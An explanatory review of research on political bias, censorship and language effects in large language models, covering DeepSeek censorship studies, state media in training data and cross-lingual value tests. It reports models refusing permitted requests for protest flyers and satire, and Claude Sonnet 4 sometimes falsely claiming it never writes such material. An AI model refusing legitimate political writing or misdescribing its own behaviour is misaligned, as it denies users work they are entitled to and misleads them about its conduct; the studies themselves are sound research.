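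*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found far less censorship in R1. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's own service, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 returned an error or a blank reply for only 12. For another 72, about 11 per cent, R1's visible reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. These cases mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage, produced either result.

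Qiu and colleagues probably found a lower rate than Naseh and colleagues because the two studies counted different things. An official statement about Taiwan uses the word "Taiwan", so it passes one study's keyword test but counts as censorship in the other. The prompts also differed, since one study asked for comments and the other mostly asked direct questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that Naseh and colleagues had tested distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. But the distilled models censored at most 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, so they could not have produced the higher rate.

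R1's answers may also depend on where it is hosted. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to eight systems. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its average distance from the other systems' answers. A judge model also scored the answers for evasiveness and framing. R1 diverged clearly from the other systems when run on DeepSeek's own service, but not when run on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 100 questions about American politics, no system diverged significantly, and the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable. Most of the comparison models were Western, so divergence here means distance from a largely Western consensus.

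The AWS result is hard to reconcile with the finding that R1's censorship is built into the downloadable model. Hosts can configure the same weights differently, which may explain the conflict, but neither study tested this. Running a DeepSeek model on an American company's servers does not reliably remove its leanings. The Oversight Board, whose study appears below, used two DeepSeek models on Google's cloud and still got overwhelmingly favourable answers about China.

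Companies can shape answers about themselves in the same way. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that Meta's chatbot diverged from other systems on questions about Meta, but the Llama 4 model behind it did not when it ran on AWS. Post-training alone can also make an American model diverge on Chinese subjects. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude, it diverged more as the share of DeepSeek answers rose, and the effect appeared after a single pass through the data.

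### A feature tied to government positions

Researchers have also looked for evidence inside the models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which researchers can break down into recurring patterns called features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026) built a shared dictionary of features for two models, reserving part of it for features that only one of them has.

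Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen tied to the Chinese government's positions. When they strengthened it, Qwen wrote text resembling propaganda, even in response to prompts about other countries. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. The Chinese feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four.

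A second comparison found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it may have inherited the feature, and the two findings are not independent. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether the features come from deliberate training or from the models' training text. The result shows that Qwen can produce the official Chinese line in a distinctive way, but it is weaker evidence of how often Qwen does so, because a feature can exist without much influence on ordinary answers.

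### Newer Chinese models

Newer models have not dropped the pattern. In a 2026 comparison of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in favourability to China in both English and Chinese. A judge model compared answers in pairs, always within one language, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B at

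P(A beats B) = sA / (sA + sB)

A competitor three times as strong as another should win 75 per cent of their pairings. In spot checks, V4 Pro's English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

The answers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, depend much more on the language of the question. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that models' answers aligned with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, as high as an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its score was 7 per cent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models.

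The US government has a stake in these results. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes the White House plan that directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, and independent researchers have found similar results. But a test for the Party's talking points cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's.

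### Refusals by American models

Models from other countries also refuse political requests. Lijffijt, De Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals and selective omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

American models sometimes also protect foreign governments from criticism, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) documents. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust, but Meta had no role in this research. In March 2026 the Board tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek, in English, from Australia. The test covered five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five freer places (Chile, Japan, Taiwan,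 the United Kingdom and the United States).

The models refused 34 per cent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or institution in the restrictive countries, and 14 per cent of the same requests about the freer ones. Most of the gap remains without the DeepSeek models, with averages of about 34 and 16 per cent. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of the ten models.

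| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. It sometimes falsely claimed that it never produced such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. The Board could not establish whether the refusals came from training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions.

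The models also refused unusually often to criticise Taiwan's authorities. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of these requests, against 47.5 per cent for the other freer places. Protecting Taiwan's president from satire hardly serves Beijing, so these refusals look more like caution around a contentious subject than sympathy for one side. (The Board's table on Taiwan seems to have mislabelled several other models. The figures beside the two Gemini models match the totals that its text gives for DeepSeek.)

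The results were very different when the Board asked for opinions on whether each leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The models declined to answer 41 per cent of these questions for each group of countries. When they answered about China, DeepSeek-V3 was favourable 100 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 per cent for Grok. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick refused equally often to write criticism of restrictive countries' authorities, but Llama said no whenever it answered a question about whether to support them.

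### A value or a rule about a topic

A refusal does not show what a model would otherwise have said. It may reflect a value, or only a rule that makes the model decline or give a fixed reply whenever a topic comes up. Official phrases are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can repeat them on certain topics without favouring the government in other contexts.

Much of the evidence suggests that Chinese models follow rules about particular subjects rather than a general political outlook. R1 usually skipped its reasoning before giving the official line, as if the subject had triggered a stored reply. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they had it summarise or translate sensitive articles. QwQ behaved differently on the website than when downloaded, which suggests a filter. R1's answers on American politics looked ordinary, although a general preference for order over dissent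 should have shown up there too. Claude refused to write a flyer against Xi but almost never expressed a favourable opinion of China's authorities, so its refusals were not a sign of approval.

Chinese models' favourable treatment of China can be counted as a value because researchers define a model's values by its behaviour. Consistent praise of one government is part of that behaviour, whether it came from a regulator's demand or from training on web pages. A value can also concern a single country, as patriotism does. The DeepSeek models could have declined the Board's opinion questions, as Claude often did, but they answered and sided with China. Buyl and colleagues also found Chinese models less favourable to China's critics after removing refusals, so refusals don't fully explain the difference.

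I think refusals alone are poor evidence of a model's values, and favourable judgements are better. The DeepSeek results suggest a bias towards China more than towards strict government. R1 was favourable in 84 per cent of its answers about China but only 2 per cent of those about Turkey, which also punishes political criticism. It was favourable in 67 per cent of its answers about Cambodia, a close partner of China, which is a little surprising if the developer only trained it on a list of Chinese subjects. These percentages come from 12 questions per country, each asked five times, so the Cambodian result could easily be due to how the questions were worded.

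A better test would ask about events that happened after a model's training ended, because its developer could not have written rules about them in advance. If the model still took China's side, even without the company's filters, topic-specific rules would be a much less plausible explanation. A pro-China leaning could exist alongside the broad everyday values that Chinese and American models seem to share.

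## The same model asked in different languages

Chinese models tend to favour China, but GPT and Claude models also describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese. Comparing one model's answers in two languages holds the developer and country of origin fixed, so neither can explain a difference. The starkest comparison in the study by Buyl and colleagues did not control for these factors in this way.

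A model's answers may differ between languages for several reasons. The model may draw more on training text in the language of the question, and that text may favor one view. It may infer that someone writing in Chinese lives in China and adapt its answer to that reader. It may be less competent in one of the languages. The two questions may also not mean quite the same thing. For example, the Chinese word *xuanchuan* covers both propaganda and ordinary publicity, so a question that uses it can be less hostile than an English version that uses "propaganda".

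Some checks can narrow down why a model's answers differ between languages. Asking about unrelated countries shows whether its answers are warmer in one language whatever the subject. Translating both answers into the same language keeps raters from knowing which language each was written in, but translation can change the tone, so it helps to show raters each pair in both languages. Researchers would still need evidence about the training to tell whether a difference comes from the training text or from the model's guess about who is reading.

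### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced Chinese state media from training data to the answers of commercial models, then looked for the same pattern in other countries. They studied state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. Their collection combined about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that they had traced to central government scripts with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

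In the first of six studies, they searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other 95 per cent. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

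When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of both state text and Chinese Wikipedia pages, copies of state text outnumbered copies of Wikipedia pages by 12 to 1. They also give a ratio of about 41 to 1, which is a little unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. Few of the documents matching state text came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

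Developers keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, so lucky guesses at formulaic official language probably do not explain the result. The models had almost certainly trained on this text, but the test did not measure whether it changed their answers.

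### Further training on scripted news

The third study tested that directly on Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training included very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining with one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first set by topic, year and length
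- general web text from CulturaX, without state-coordinated documents.

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 fine-tuned only on the instructions. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy and not an autocracy, while the version trained on general web text still called it an autocracy.

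The contrast between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part, because both sets of articles covered similar events in the same language. Chinese-language news coverage alone therefore does not explain the whole effect. The contrast probably understates the influence of state control, since the state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose scripts share many characters with simplified Chinese. It was weaker in English. If commercial models learn in a similar way, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

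A journal referee objected that training a small model almost entirely on propaganda does not resemble commercial training. The objection is fair, although two of the three sets were not scripted. The model also saw the Chinese text late in training, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism but not how strongly it operates in commercial models.

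### Commercial models in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants then read each pair of answers in a single language, without knowing which was the translation, and chose the more favourable one. For questions about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time. For other topics they did so 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not just more positive about everything in Chinese.

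The researchers repeated the comparison on four models, with a language model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of pairs for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. They showed no consistent preference on questions about the United States and Britain.

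The gap was larger in the more capable model of each pair, but two pairs are too few to establish that it grows with scale. If capability made no difference, both pairs would still show this pattern a quarter of the time. The models in each pair also differ in more than size. For example, GPT-4o is newer than GPT-3.5 and was trained differently.

Another problem is that the measure records how often the Chinese answer wins, not by how much. Under a bell-curve model like the one Mazeika and colleagues used, the rise from Sonnet to Opus could mean that the average gap became 2.4 times as large. It could equally mean that the gap stayed the same and the random variation in answers fell by nearly 60 per cent. More capable models do tend to answer more consistently.

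Large models' values could be converging even if the gap between their Chinese and English answers were really widening. If they all learn from the same Chinese text, they could agree more with one another within each language as that gap grows.

The fifth study used questions from real people, taking 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. WildChat's users are volunteers and may not be typical. In a separate sample of political requests from WildChat users, half asked for text such as school essays or work documents, and only 30 per cent sought information or opinions. Slanted answers may therefore often end up in text that other people read.

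On questions about China, the developer seems to matter more than the language. When DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both answered in Chinese, R1 was more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the prompts. Pan and Xu similarly found that a model's origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the Chinese result, similar gaps should appear elsewhere. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. This rule includes Vietnam but excludes Arabic-speaking countries, because no single government dominates what people write in Arabic. Four GPT and Claude models answered about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The researchers compared the results with Reporters Without Borders'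 World Press Freedom Index.

The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government and institutions were in the national language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more favourable in English.

Countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways. Several, such as Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, have languages with little text online, and a model trained on little text in a language might give blander and therefore kinder answers in it. The researchers excluded the languages that GPT-4o translated least reliably. They also asked about the United States and China in all the national languages. Blander answers should have produced the same pattern there, but the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. Answers about China were still somewhat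 more favourable in the languages of the less free countries.

The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and when Chinese did, except for Claude Sonnet. It was much weaker for questions about named leaders, which is surprising because state media often cover leaders. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians. A simpler explanation may be that about half the leaders belonged to the opposition, whom state media are unlikely to praise.

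The models in these studies are now old, so Waight and colleagues built a companion website that repeats three of the studies on current ones, including the DeepSeek V4 Pro that ranked first for favourability to China. Across 38 countries, the lower a country's press freedom, the more favourable the models tended to be in its national language compared with English. The correlation was −0.89, which shows a close relationship but not how large the differences between languages were. Every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases.

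Waight and colleagues name two main limits of their work. Their collection captures only part of the Chinese state's influence on the media, and almost none of the indirect effects, such as what people write after reading official news. Nobody can compare a commercial model with a version of it trained without state-influenced text. They concede that the results of each of their six studies have other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together.

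That argument is persuasive for China, where the researchers found the text, showed that models had memorised it and produced the effect by adding it to the training data. For other countries, the evidence is only a correlation. In both cases, part of the gap could also arise because models adjust their answers to who the user appears to be. Researchers could test this by asking in English while saying that the user lives in Beijing. If the answers shifted as much as they do when the question is in Chinese, the Chinese training text would matter less than it appears to.

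The team also asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the languages of 59 countries. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American answer 51 to 69 per cent of the time. GPT-4o gave the country's own answer about 17 per cent of the time when nearly all speakers of the language lived there, and 8 per cent when only 60 per cent of them did. National institutions influence answers in their own language, but here the models' shared tendency to give the American answer was much stronger.

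### Smaller differences in general values

The language of the question seems to matter less for values that do not concern a particular government. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, and retested 11 of the models in Russian. One set of scenarios contrasted religious or traditional authority with secular attitudes, and the other contrasted obedience with personal freedom and equality. A model's score was the share of its choices that favored the secular or freer option.

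Changing the language moved the average model's score by about 0.03 on the freedom scale and 0.04 on the secular scale, both of which run from 0 to 1. On the freedom scale, that is a net change of about three scenarios out of 112. The models' order stayed largely the same between English and Russian, with rank correlations of 0.90 for freedom and 0.79 for secularism. The model's role had a much larger effect than the language. Models chose the secular or freer option 80 per cent of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour and 57 per cent of the time when acting for a user.

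The models' stable ranking across the two languages is weaker evidence than it looks. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where a text check could identify the secular or freer option, that option came second, and the researchers never swapped the order in the main test. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore score high in both languages and keep its rank, whatever its values. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but the details of the pilot have not survived. Two of the 11 models also gave identical answers in English, so they may be one model under two names.

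By contrast, the same group's 2025 study had found that one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did in the same language. That study used short attitude questions, and the researchers think more detailed scenarios make models less sensitive to language. They may be right, but the two studies also used different value scales, models and languages.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) also found that language had fairly small effects. They asked two American and two Chinese models, in English and Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. They scored the answers on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. For most models and dimensions, language made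 no statistically significant difference. The exceptions they name are GPT-4.1 on avoiding uncertainty and long-term thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 on hierarchy and long-term thinking.

Some changes did not go in the expected direction. Hofstede's surveys put China well above the United States in acceptance of hierarchy, but DeepSeek scored lower on it in Chinese (−0.43) than in English (−0.22), on a scale from −2 to +2. The lack of significant differences is only modest evidence of stability, because some dimensions had few statements (long-term thinking had 24). The translations came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

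Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the culture of the country where they were built. Their main comparison is less convincing than the language result. It used only statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, and it tested each group in its home language. Across all the relevant statements, DeepSeek's attitude to hierarchy was close to that of the American models.

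### Why the studies disagree

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences. The researchers gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in six languages and measured how well the models' verdicts matched human ones, using an F1 score from 0 to 1. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

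These scores do not directly measure a change in the models' values. Suppose a model gives the same ten verdicts in English and Hindi. If English speakers agree with eight of them and Hindi speakers with four, its accuracy is half as high in Hindi even though its verdicts are the same. For the translated dilemmas, the human verdicts stayed fixed, so a lower score does mean that some of the model's verdicts changed. But the cause could be poorer understanding of the language, especially in the smallest models, which had only about 2 billion parameters.

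Other results in the study suggest shared values. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, models matched the annotators slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese. Farid and colleagues also examined the explanations given by one model, Qwen3.5-27B. These relied mainly on consequences in five of the six languages, but more on duties in Hindi. The researchers conclude that judgements differ between languages much more than the moral ideas behind them do.

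The choice of measure therefore accounts for part of the disagreement. F1 scores reflect competence as well as values. GYROval's averages can hide changes that cancel out, as when Russian makes a model more permissive about family and less so about work. The pairwise comparisons of Waight and colleagues can make small differences look large, because if the Chinese answer were always slightly warmer, it would win every comparison. Nobody has yet applied one measure to both political and everyday questions in the same languages.

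Topic probably explains much of the rest. Chinese state media write constantly about leaders and institutions, but there is no comparable mass of coordinated text about how to settle a family dispute. Answers to the two kinds of question can even shift in opposite directions. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, asking in Russian made models more favourable to Russia's supporters and put them on the conservative side. In GYROval, asking in Russian moved ten of the 11 models slightly towards personal freedom. This suggests that Russian text does not give models a generally conservative outlook.
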